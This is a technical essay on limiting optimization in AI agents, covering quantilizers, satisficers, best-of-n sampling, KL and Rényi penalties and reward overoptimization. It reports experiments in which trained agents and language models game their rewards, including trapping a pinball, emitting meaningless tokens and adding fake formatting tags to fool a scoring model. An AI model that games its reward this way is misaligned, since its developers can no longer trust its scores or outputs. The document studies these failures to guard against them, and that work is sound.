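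Taylor analyzed this case as a series of independent games in which both the proxy scores and the hidden costs add up. The independence matters because one decision can change the circumstances of the next. If a delivery robot takes a shortcut along a railway line, it makes its next decisions somewhere human couriers almost never go. The average harm of couriers' decisions on ordinary streets then can't be used to predict what the robot might do.

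Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, works with a more general version of the quantilizer that she had developed earlier. It applies to any process with a finite number of states in which the agent's action affects which state comes next. Harm may depend on the state the agent is in, and the agent's choices may lead it to new states. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

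average proxy score − *η* × the largest value, over all states, of (agent's share of time in the state ÷ human's share)

where *η* is the weight on hidden harm, and the shares can give less weight to the distant future. The formula comes from the same kind of game as Taylor's, except that the adversary attaches the hidden harm to a state instead of an action.

For example, if a human administrator keeps the backup system off 0.1% of the time and the agent keeps it off 5%, the factor for that state is 50. If no other state has a higher factor, the agent's expected hidden harm is at most 50 times the human's, even after a million decisions. The rule also covers the ten permissions, but only if each state's description records which permissions the program holds. A person almost never holds all ten, so a policy that spent much time in that state would incur a very large penalty.

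This version no longer draws from a simple top fraction, because the environment limits which combinations of states the agent can reach. It still generally needs to randomize, whereas an ordinary maximizer facing the same process never does. Kosoy proves that a computer can find an exact solution in polynomial time, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But it requires the probability of every transition between states and the amount of time people spend in each state, and nobody has those numbers for an office.

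### A human judge for each short stretch

In another version, she has the user judge the work at short intervals. The base distribution is how the user would act, and the proxy is the user's estimate, at the end of each interval, of the chance of eventual success. Throughout the game, a chess system of this kind would repeatedly look for a short series of moves leading to a position that the user would consider good but would need luck to reach alone. She expects it to play much better than the user, though worse than a program that simply tries to win.

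One danger is that the system corrupts the user's judgment, for instance through manipulation. If the probability of this is *ε* in a stretch where the user acts alone, it is at most *ε*/*q* when the system acts. If *ε* is one in a million and *q* is 0.01, the limit is one in 10,000 per stretch. Over 1,000 stretches the risk could reach nearly 10%, compared with 0.1% for the user alone. That is serious, but it is still only about 100 times the user's own risk, because the user's judgment makes a fresh start possible after each stretch. The calculation assumes that *ε* stays as low in the unusual positions the system reaches.

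A critic worried that the system might pursue a distant goal through steps that each looked acceptable. She replied that it has no distant goal, since in each stretch it aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of that stretch. The critic accepted this but pointed out that the design then depends heavily on those evaluations. In chess, for example, people misjudge many of the best moves. She treats quantilizing as a proof that some system could meet her safety requirement, and leaves open whether a better strategy exists.

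### Corrupted rewards

So far the pool has come from human behavior. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that has no human examples and learns only from rewards, some of which are false. For instance, a robot's reward sensor might give a very high reading in the shower, where the robot does nothing useful.

An agent that maximizes the reward it observes may settle permanently in a state that gives a false reward, even if it can reach every state and stay there, only a few states give false rewards, and many states are truly good. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true value can do just as badly. If it cannot tell false rewards from accurate ones, it still ends up preferring some particular observed reward, which may be false.

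Their quantilizing agent visits every state, draws one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least *δ*, and stays there. Suppose *m* of the *N* states are false, and rewards run from 0 to 1. The assumption about good states implies that at least (1 − *δ*)*N* states pass the threshold, so the agent's average true reward is at least

*δ* × (1 − *m*/((1 − *δ*)*N*))

The best threshold is 1 − √(*m*/*N*). With one false state among 1,000, this is about 0.97, and at least 32 states pass. The agent picks the false one at most about 3% of the time, and its average reward is within about 0.06 of the maximum.

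As in the visa lottery, the outcome depends on what counts as an entry. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth 0.99, and 99 actions lead to a false state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. A random action nearly always leads to the false state, whereas a random draw between the two states picks the honest one half the time. For this reason, common ways of adding randomness to reinforcement learning give little protection.

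Drawing from whole plans can fail in the same way. If many routes lead to a single state with a falsely high reward, most of the plans with high observed rewards may go there. Everitt and colleagues therefore group plans by the states that provide their rewards and draw among those states. Their guarantee is weak if the agent must spend much of its time traveling between good states, and they say the general method is unsuitable for practical use.

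They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One false tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four good tiles were worth 0.9 each. Empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning is a standard method that mostly takes the action with the highest learned value, and the softmax version favors high-value actions less strictly.

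| Agent | 1 good tile | 2 good tiles | 4 good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, *δ* = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, *δ* = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, *δ* = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer did far better when there were several good tiles. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and include the rest, so with one good tile each quantilizer should have averaged about 0.45. The results of 0.13 and 0.05 in the first column suggest that the program was not drawing evenly between the two tiles. Results also varied a lot from run to run, because a quantilizer that draws the false tile stays on it.

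Drawing at random helps only because false rewards tend to be where a maximizer will look. Everitt and colleagues say it wouldn't help if false rewards were scattered at random. They prefer to let the agent check a state's reward from several other states, so that accurate observations can outweigh false ones, and they suggest quantilizing where such checks aren't possible.

### Learning from human play

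Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in 2019, using recordings of people playing. In each task, a reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximize the proxy found a way to game it:

| Task | Recorded runs | Proxy | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
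| Video Pinball | 380 | The game's own score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

In Mountain Car, the true score depended on finishing quickly. In Hopper, it depended on staying up and moving forward. In Video Pinball, it was the game's score minus a penalty for trapping the ball.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded runs by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction *q*. This is a practical way to approximate drawing from whole plans. Carey compared the quantilizer with the maximizer and with a network that imitated all the runs.

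The quantilizers had higher true scores than the maximizers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with *q* = 0.01. Quantilizers with a larger *q* were not much better than imitation in Hopper, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too generous.

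This pattern differs from what the theory predicts. Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the quantilizer's guarantee, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score. Carey notes that the networks only approximated the intended distribution and learned from a limited sample of it. That sample shrinks as *q* falls, and the top 1% of 380 pinball runs is only about four.

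The Hopper result is also weak evidence that randomness itself helps, because during play the network moved each joint by the average of the movements it predicted instead of drawing one at random. Its advantage over imitation presumably came from learning from better examples.

### Satisficing

A designer could also try to limit optimization by giving the agent a goal it can fully achieve. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent that wants an average of nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure it has built ten, it has met its goal, so it doesn't build more or keep recounting the ones it has.

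A satisficer's target rules out too few plans. If the target is at least nine paperclips, building a maximizer to make them will almost certainly meet it, so that plan is acceptable too. The maximizer might then continue unsupervised long after the target is met.

A satisficer is indifferent between this outcome and any other above its target, so what it does depends on how it breaks ties. If it searches simple plans first, and building a maximizer is simple, it may well build one. Unlike a quantilizer, it has no base distribution to make such a plan unlikely, unless its designer adds one.

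### Aiming at an average

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and colleagues have designed agents that try to hit a target exactly on average. Such an agent has no more reason to exceed the target than to fall short of it. *Aspiration-based designs 2: Formal framework, basic algorithm* explains the basic method using the example of a household robot that shops for apples.

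Suppose the robot should bring home an average of 2.5 apples. It can stay at home and get none, or walk to the market and buy one or two packs of three. It first works out the range that each action allows, which is exactly 0 for staying at home and 3 to 6 for walking. It then takes the point in each range closest to the target, giving 0 and 3. If it walks with probability *p*, it will average 3*p* apples, so it needs

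3*p* = 2.5, or *p* = 5/6

The robot therefore walks to the market with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, and stays at home with probability 1/6.

The method also works over a series of decisions, because the robot revises its target as it goes. Suppose it can take a bus that reaches the market before closing time two times in three. Taking the bus can yield an average of between 2 and 4 apples. This range includes the robot's target of 2.5, so it can take the bus without tossing a coin first. If it arrives in time, its new target is 3.75 apples, which it meets by buying two packs a quarter of the time and one pack otherwise. If it arrives too late, it gets none. The overall average is 2/3 × 3.75, which equals the original target of 2.5.

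The average stays exactly on target however long the series, provided the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. This is a stronger guarantee than separate quantilizer draws can give, but it applies only to the quantity the agent measures. An agent could restore Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level "on average" by choosing at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The method therefore avoids mixing extreme policies and looks for actions that are individually close to the target.

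*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures at once. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each. At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely, then picks others that would move the averages in different directions. It chooses among these candidates at random, using probabilities that keep the averages on target and favor the freely chosen action as much as possible.

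That freedom lets the designer add safety rules. For example, the agent can favor actions that resemble what people do, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could make the world very unpredictable. The designer can also set a target for the probability of a particular disaster, such as at most one in a thousand. But she has to specify the disaster in advance, whereas a quantilizer limits harms that nobody has thought of.

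Dima and colleagues suggest using the safety rules to weight a random choice, and recommend against maximizing even these rules. They argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is a useful precaution in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. This is true only if few of the adequate actions are harmful.

The numerical experiments used randomly generated decision trees with two actions at each step. The results suggest that the work needed to prepare the method grows only in proportion to the number of measures, but the experiments did not test whether the agents were safe.

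### Building one

The LessWrong forum's reference entry, *Quantilization*, described quantilizers in December 2024 as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, a commenter who co-wrote a related proposal for risk-averse AI systems called the quantilizer a cool idea but thought training one was an open problem.

Everitt, Carey, Dima and their coauthors ran their experiments in grids, games and abstract decision trees, and none used a language model. A language model makes many more decisions than any of those agents, because it writes one token, a short piece of text, at a time. Even a *q* of 0.99 for each token could make a particular 1,000-token answer about 23,000 times as likely as it would be without quantilization.

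## Best-of-n sampling and KL penalties in language models

Developers can avoid this compounding by choosing among whole answers instead of single tokens. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to the same prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

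### How best-of-n compares with a quantilizer

Suppose the model gives a particular answer with probability *p*. Best-of-n can return that answer only if it appears among the *n* drafts, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the original model gives an answer with probability *p*, best-of-n returns it with probability at most *n* × *p*, however highly the reward model scores it. The same limit applies to any group of answers, so best-of-n has the same probability cap as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the probability that best-of-n returns each answer to work out how far the method can move from the original model.

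Best-of-*n* gets less out of that cap than the quantilizer does. If the model's answers are ranked by score with no ties, the best-of-*n* winner is on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way up the ranking, while the quantilizer averages 1 − 1/(2*n*). For *n* = 10, these are the 91st and 95th percentiles. Best-of-10 does worse because about 35% of the time none of its ten drafts is in the top tenth, where the quantilizer always picks. Best-of-*n* would need 19 drafts to average the 95th percentile, which would raise the cap to 19.

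A developer with more computing power could get closer to a quantilizer by writing more drafts and choosing at random among the best few. With *N* drafts and a random choice among the best *k*, the cap is *N*/*k*:

| Drafts | Choice | Cap | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The best one | 10 | 90.9 |
| 20 | Random from the best 2 | 10 | 92.9 |
| 100 | Random from the best 10 | 10 | 94.6 |
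| – | 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 95.0 |

Generating 100 drafts instead of 10 takes ten times as much compute and gains less than four percentile points, so best-of-10 is a sensible approximation for most purposes.

The cap applies only to a single selection. If an agent selects separately at each step of a task, the caps multiply, as they do with repeated quantilizer draws.

### The policy that a KL penalty favors

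Best-of-n has to write *n* answers for every one it uses. The alternative is to train the model so that its first answer scores well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then adjust the language model to earn more reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that a model trained on reward alone may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually one that has learned to imitate good human answers:

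average reward − *β* × KL divergence

The KL divergence is calculated by dividing the trained model's probability for each answer by the reference model's, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging over the answers the trained model gives. It is measured in nats. The weight *β* sets how strict the penalty is.

It is possible to work out exactly which policy does best. Write π₀(*y*) for the reference model's probability of giving answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) for the reward. Define a new policy

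π*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective for any policy π then gives

*β* × log *Z* − *β* × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Privacy researchers use a rule of the same form, the exponential mechanism.

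Like a quantilizer, this policy is random and starts from a base distribution. But it multiplies an answer's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose nearly all answers have a reward of 0, *β* is 1, and the reference model gives one unusual answer once in a billion times. The probability of that answer under π* depends on its reward:

| Reward of the unusual answer | Its new probability |
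|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 25 | 99% |

Best-of-10 would give this answer at most once in 100 million runs in all three cases, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

If rewards can't go below 0 or above some maximum *R*, then *Z* is at least 1, and no answer can become more than exp(*R*/*β*) times as likely. A KL penalty with bounded rewards therefore imposes a probability cap, but the cap is useful only if the penalty is strict. With rewards between 0 and 1, the cap is about 150 when *β* is 0.2 and about 485 million when *β* is 0.05.

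### A large change at a small cost

Some developers adjust *β* during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. This limits the average change, but a rare action can still become vastly more common. Suppose a model raises the probability of one action from one in a billion to one in a hundred and scales everything else down slightly. The KL divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15 nats

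Raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion action to 1% makes it ten million times as likely. Best-of-2 sampling at most doubles the probability of anything, yet it has a larger KL divergence from the original policy. The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 0.19 nats for *n* = 2 and 1.40 for *n* = 10. A policy with a divergence of 1.40 nats could take the one-in-a-billion action about 8% of the time.

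The KL divergence is so small because it is an average. The action's probability rises by a factor of ten million, but the logarithm of that factor is only about 16, and the action makes up only 1% of the model's choices. A limit of 0.15 nats keeps the action's probability at or below about 1%, which is far too high if the action is catastrophic.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether training would ever favor such a policy depends on how large the errors in the reward can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. Their main result concerns heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of a reward above *t* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

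For example, suppose the chance that the reference model's answer has a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³ for large *t*. A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion answers. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 or more to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, as before. The model can get a similar gain with less divergence from more extreme answers. A reward above a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising this to one in 100,000 also adds about 10 or more to the average, but produces a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a reward above *t* fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, each of these changes would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

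Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If the true value is not heavy-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly raise it, so the model earns a huge reward while its answers are on average little better than before. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, but the theorem doesn't show that the model does damage or that training will find one of these policies.

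They also prove that the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker, provided that true value has no upper limit, errors are independent of it, and neither is heavy-tailed. Without independence, this can fail even when neither is heavy-tailed. Suppose the reward model is accurate about very good and very bad answers but makes large errors, in both directions, about mediocre ones. The highest scores will then mostly go to mediocre answers that the model overrates, and extreme selection will gain nothing.

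Heavy tails are a problem for quantilizers too. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that, like a quantilizer, draws from the reference distribution but accepts only answers whose reward is above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to its level under the reference distribution. The cap still holds at every threshold, but a quantilizer with a very small *q* may take on extra risk for almost no benefit.

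They tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, produce heavy-tailed scores. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. Most distributions looked roughly normal, without heavy tails, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. A language model that output the best of these strings 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats of KL divergence, while its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

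This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger for those two models. But sampling can't reveal much about one-in-a-billion answers, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Other rewards, such as the profits of a trading system, clearly have heavy tails.

### Rényi penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability. It has an adjustable order, *α*. For *α* above 1, it is

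log(average of (π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))^(*α* − 1)) / (*α* − 1)

where the average is over the trained model's answers. As *α* approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As *α* grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest increase in the probability of any answer, so a limit on it is a probability cap. The table compares three policies in nats.

| Policy | KL divergence | Rényi, order 2 | Log of largest increase |
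|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 1.66 | 2.30 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| One-in-a-billion action raised to 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 | 16.1 |

By KL divergence, the third policy is the most cautious, but by the other two measures it is by far the most extreme.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−*t*^*θ*), up to scale, for some positive *θ*. These tails are heavy when *θ* is below 1. For such rewards, limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise, so a model can no longer earn a huge reward with almost no divergence. The tail in the 1/*t*³ example is heavier than the theorem allows, but a simpler argument covers it. The average reward can't rise by more than its standard deviation times √(exp(*D*) − 1), where *D* is the Rényi divergence of order 2. For best-of-10, *D* is 1.66 nats, so the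 limit is about 2.1 standard deviations.

Both results limit the proxy reward, so they rule out one way for training to go wrong but don't guarantee that the answers improve.

Zhang and colleagues also derive the best policy under a Rényi limit. It never gives answers below a certain reward *t*, and it multiplies the probability of the others by an amount proportional to

(*r*(*y*) − *t*)^(1/(*α* − 1))

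At order 2, the multiplier grows in proportion to the reward above *t*, much more slowly than the exponential growth under a KL penalty. As the order increases, the exponent approaches zero, so the multipliers for all answers above the threshold become equal and the policy approaches a quantilizer. KL penalties and quantilizers are the two ends of one family, with Rényi penalties between them.

In their first experiment, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a small reward model's scores and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. They created heavy tails by raising the scores to powers as high as 10, which preserves their order. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's ratings rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they generally rose and leveled off.

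A second experiment used a known attack in which a model learns to produce often meaningless strings of tokens that a reward model rates highly. The heavy tails here came from the reward model's own flaws. An independent reward model's ratings again rose and then fell under a KL penalty, and leveled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

The comparison probably favors the Rényi penalty a little. Both experiments used the same weight for every penalty, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so a Rényi penalty was stricter for the same change in the model. Some of its stability may have come simply from less optimization.

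### Overoptimization curves

Training can overoptimize a reward even when the reward isn't heavy-tailed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiments on overoptimization at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimized language models for the smaller models' scores, and measured how the gold score changed.

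It rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these formulas, where *a* and *b* are constants that differ between the two methods:

- For best-of-n, *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*).
- For reinforcement learning, *d* × (*a* − *b* × log *d*).

According to the first formula, the gain from best-of-n peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then held in tests up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL divergence.

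Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline in the gold score. A larger language model didn't make it start earlier, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty ended the optimization sooner, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it, so stopping early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

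They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, and concluded that KL is a poor way to compare methods. They note that a small but well-aimed change could greatly alter a model's behavior within a small KL budget. The one-in-a-billion example is an extreme case of this.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that the gold score fell because the errors were not independent of true value. Overrated answers may also tend to be bad ones, so a policy that produces more of the former may produce more of the latter.

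Later work found similar declines in some other settings. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran thousands of small simulations, such as agents moving around a grid, and found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a reward model, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too.

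The most recent update asks how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of *K* and log *M*)

where *K* is the KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. A developer should therefore let *K* grow with the logarithm of *M*. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the useful KL budget but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

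A developer can use this rule to determine how much optimization is worthwhile on average. It does not protect against rare disasters, because it is based on a model in which answer quality follows a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very unlikely.

### Bounded and pessimistic rewards

A developer can also change the reward itself. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, to the difference between an answer's score and the score of a reference answer. Early improvements then raise the reward a lot, while further increases in an already high score barely raise it.

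They trained a 2-billion-parameter model using several versions of the reward, and another AI system compared the model's answers from before and after this training. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
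| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The upper clipping limit rose with the running average as the model learned to earn more reward, which may be why clipping failed. In a separate test, fixed ceilings on the reward did reduce the problem.

A bounded reward gives a KL penalty a probability cap, but the cap here is too loose to explain this success. Fu and colleagues set *β* to 0.005, which puts the cap at exp(200), a number with 87 digits. They attribute the improvement mainly to more stable training, since very large rewards disrupt the part of the system that predicts future reward. The sigmoid had little effect on a model's peak performance. Its main benefit was to keep performance from collapsing after the peak, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

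Bounding the reward has a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading system with clipped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Bounding also doesn't help with best-of-n, because the sigmoid doesn't change which draft scores highest.

A reward model can improve best-of-n only by ranking the drafts differently. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, repeatedly use best-of-n to pick the answers the reward model scores highest, then train the model to lower those scores while still fitting recorded human preferences. High scores remain only where the human data supports them. On a standard task, summarizing online posts, best-of-n summaries beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic reward model, compared with 32.0% with the ordinary one.

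They then used the pessimistic model for reinforcement learning without any KL penalty. The resulting language model moved far from its starting point and still performed about as well as the leading alternatives, or better. Distance from the base distribution is therefore a sign that the reward model may be scoring answers unlike those in its training data, rather than a harm in itself. A better reward model allows more distance.

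*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n in another way, by subtracting a penalty from the score of any draft that is unusual for the language model. The penalty lowers the scores of strange answers that the reward model overrates, but it would presumably also lower the score of an unusually good idea.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes the threshold beyond which more selection becomes harmful. It also discusses Best-of-Poisson, a variant in which the number of drafts is random and the cap is the average number of drafts.

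A developer could use both pessimistic rewards and probability caps, because they deal with different errors. Xu and colleagues' method can correct only errors that its own search finds, whereas a cap limits how often the model gives a bad answer that nobody has found.

### Do reasoning models still have a KL penalty?

Much recent reinforcement learning trains models to reason through problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report that developers have generally dropped the KL penalty for this kind of training so that models can move further from where they started. They cite the 2025 technical reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, but note that the Kimi team kept the penalty to make training more stable.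 All three model families have downloadable weights, so these examples don't show whether companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the penalty.

Their own experiments suggest when it is safe to drop the penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems. In one version a program checked the final answer, and in the other a small language model acted as the judge. They also tested gradient regularization, their alternative to the KL penalty. This method steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the model would greatly change its score. They reason that errors in the reward often produce such peaks. The table shows how many test problems the model solved.

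| Training | Checked by a program | Scored by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty made almost no difference, except with a smaller model, where it lowered the share of problems solved from 52.1% to 44.2%. When a language model did the scoring, training without the penalty left the model almost unable to solve the problems. In such runs, the researchers saw models add excessive brackets and made-up formatting tags, which fooled the scoring model.

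Dropping the penalty is thus reasonable when the reward is nearly impossible to fake. But many tasks people want AI agents to do, such as writing a sound legal argument, have no exact check. Even an automated check may miss things the developer cares about. For example, code can pass its test suite and also delete a backup.

Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in both columns, but it doesn't keep the model close to a base distribution, so it offers no probability cap. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favor a wrong answer if the reward there has a broad, flat peak.

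### Is the trained model still a trusted base?

Best-of-n sampling can be no safer than the model that writes the drafts. Like a quantilizer, it can raise the probability of any errors in its base distribution, including harmful behaviors that reinforcement learning has added.

Best-of-n also can't recover abilities lost to bad training. The model that learned to fool its judge solved 1.9% of the problems. Even with ten drafts per problem and a perfect way to pick the right one, it would solve less than 18%, which is less than half the share it solved with a single draft before training.

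A KL penalty can gradually lose its connection to human behavior. In a method called reference resets, developers regularly replace the reference model with the current version of the model being trained. Ackermann and colleagues found that this usually improved results, and on one summarization task it raised a small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. But they also show that, in theory, the best policy after *i* rounds is the same as with a single penalty *i* times weaker. With rewards between 0 and 1 and *β* at 0.2, the cap on how many times more likely an output can become, relative to the original reference model, is about 150 after one round and more than 3 million after three.

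Developers could instead keep a model from before reinforcement learning as a fixed base distribution. How much performance this would sacrifice depends on how much the later training added. In the mathematics experiment, training raised the share of problems solved from 37.5% to about 73%, which on average only doubles the chance of a correct answer. A cap of 10 might have allowed most of that gain. But on tasks that the earlier model almost never manages, a cap of 10 would still leave success very unlikely, as it does for a quantilizer. The models that people most want for difficult work have moved furthest from any distribution that describes ordinary human behavior.

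After training, it is also hard to measure the change that matters, which is whether a kind of behavior has become more common across all the ways to carry it out. A developer who has both the original and trained models can calculate exactly how much more likely training made a particular answer. But small changes in each token's probability compound, so a long answer can become thousands of times as likely even if it says nothing new or dangerous. To measure the change in a kind of behavior, the developer has to sample from both models and recognize the behavior when it appears, which is impractical for very rare behavior.

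## Whether the case for lotteries carries over to AI agents

Quantilizers, best-of-n sampling and KL penalties all leave an AI system's choices partly to chance. Public institutions mostly use chance to thwart other people, such as bribers and cheats. An AI system may face no such opponents, in which case a basic result in decision theory implies that it gains nothing by randomizing.

### Why a lone agent has no use for a coin

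Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, asks whether it could ever make sense for a driver who reaches a stop sign at an empty intersection to toss a coin to decide whether to stop. Suppose stopping uses time and fuel worth 1.1 units, the fine for not stopping is 20 units, and there is a 10% chance that a patrol officer is watching. The expected loss is 2 units from driving through and 1.55 from tossing a coin, so the driver should stop. Tossing a coin can't beat the better option because its expected loss is the average of the two options' losses.

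The same reasoning covers any number of options. If a policy takes action *a* with probability *P*(*a*), and *V*(*a*) is that action's expected value, then

Σ *P*(*a*) × *V*(*a*) ≤ the largest *V*(*a*)

Randomizing does no harm when several options tie for best, but it can't improve on them.

By this standard, a quantilizer looks wasteful because its designer has no reason to choose at random. In the earlier example, 1,000 equally likely actions have proxy scores from 1 to 1,000, and one of them does hidden damage of 1,000,000. If the designer thinks every action is equally likely to be the harmful one, she expects damage of 1,000 from any policy. She should then take the top-scoring action, because a 0.1-quantilizer would lower the expected score by 49.5 points without reducing the damage she expects. If she thinks high-scoring actions are more likely to be harmful, she should subtract each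 action's expected damage from its score and take the action with the highest result.

The argument assumes that the agent has settled probabilities for every way the world might be, and that its method of choosing doesn't affect the world. It also assumes that the agent can carry out any fixed strategy, which is false if it has very little memory. Icard gives the example of an agent that watches a coin being tossed and can remember only its current guess about the coin's bias. The coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 90% of the time. Without randomness, the best the agent can do is guess 99% until the first tails and 90% forever after. By 500 tosses it is hardly better than chance, because even the 99% coin has almost certainly landed tails by then. An agent that switches back to guessing 99% with a 3% chance each time it sees heads is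 right about 77% of the time, however long it watches.

So a lone agent with settled beliefs can sometimes benefit from randomness. But in this case the randomness makes up for missing memory, and that gives the agent no reason to avoid the options it ranks highest.

### Yudkowsky's case against noise

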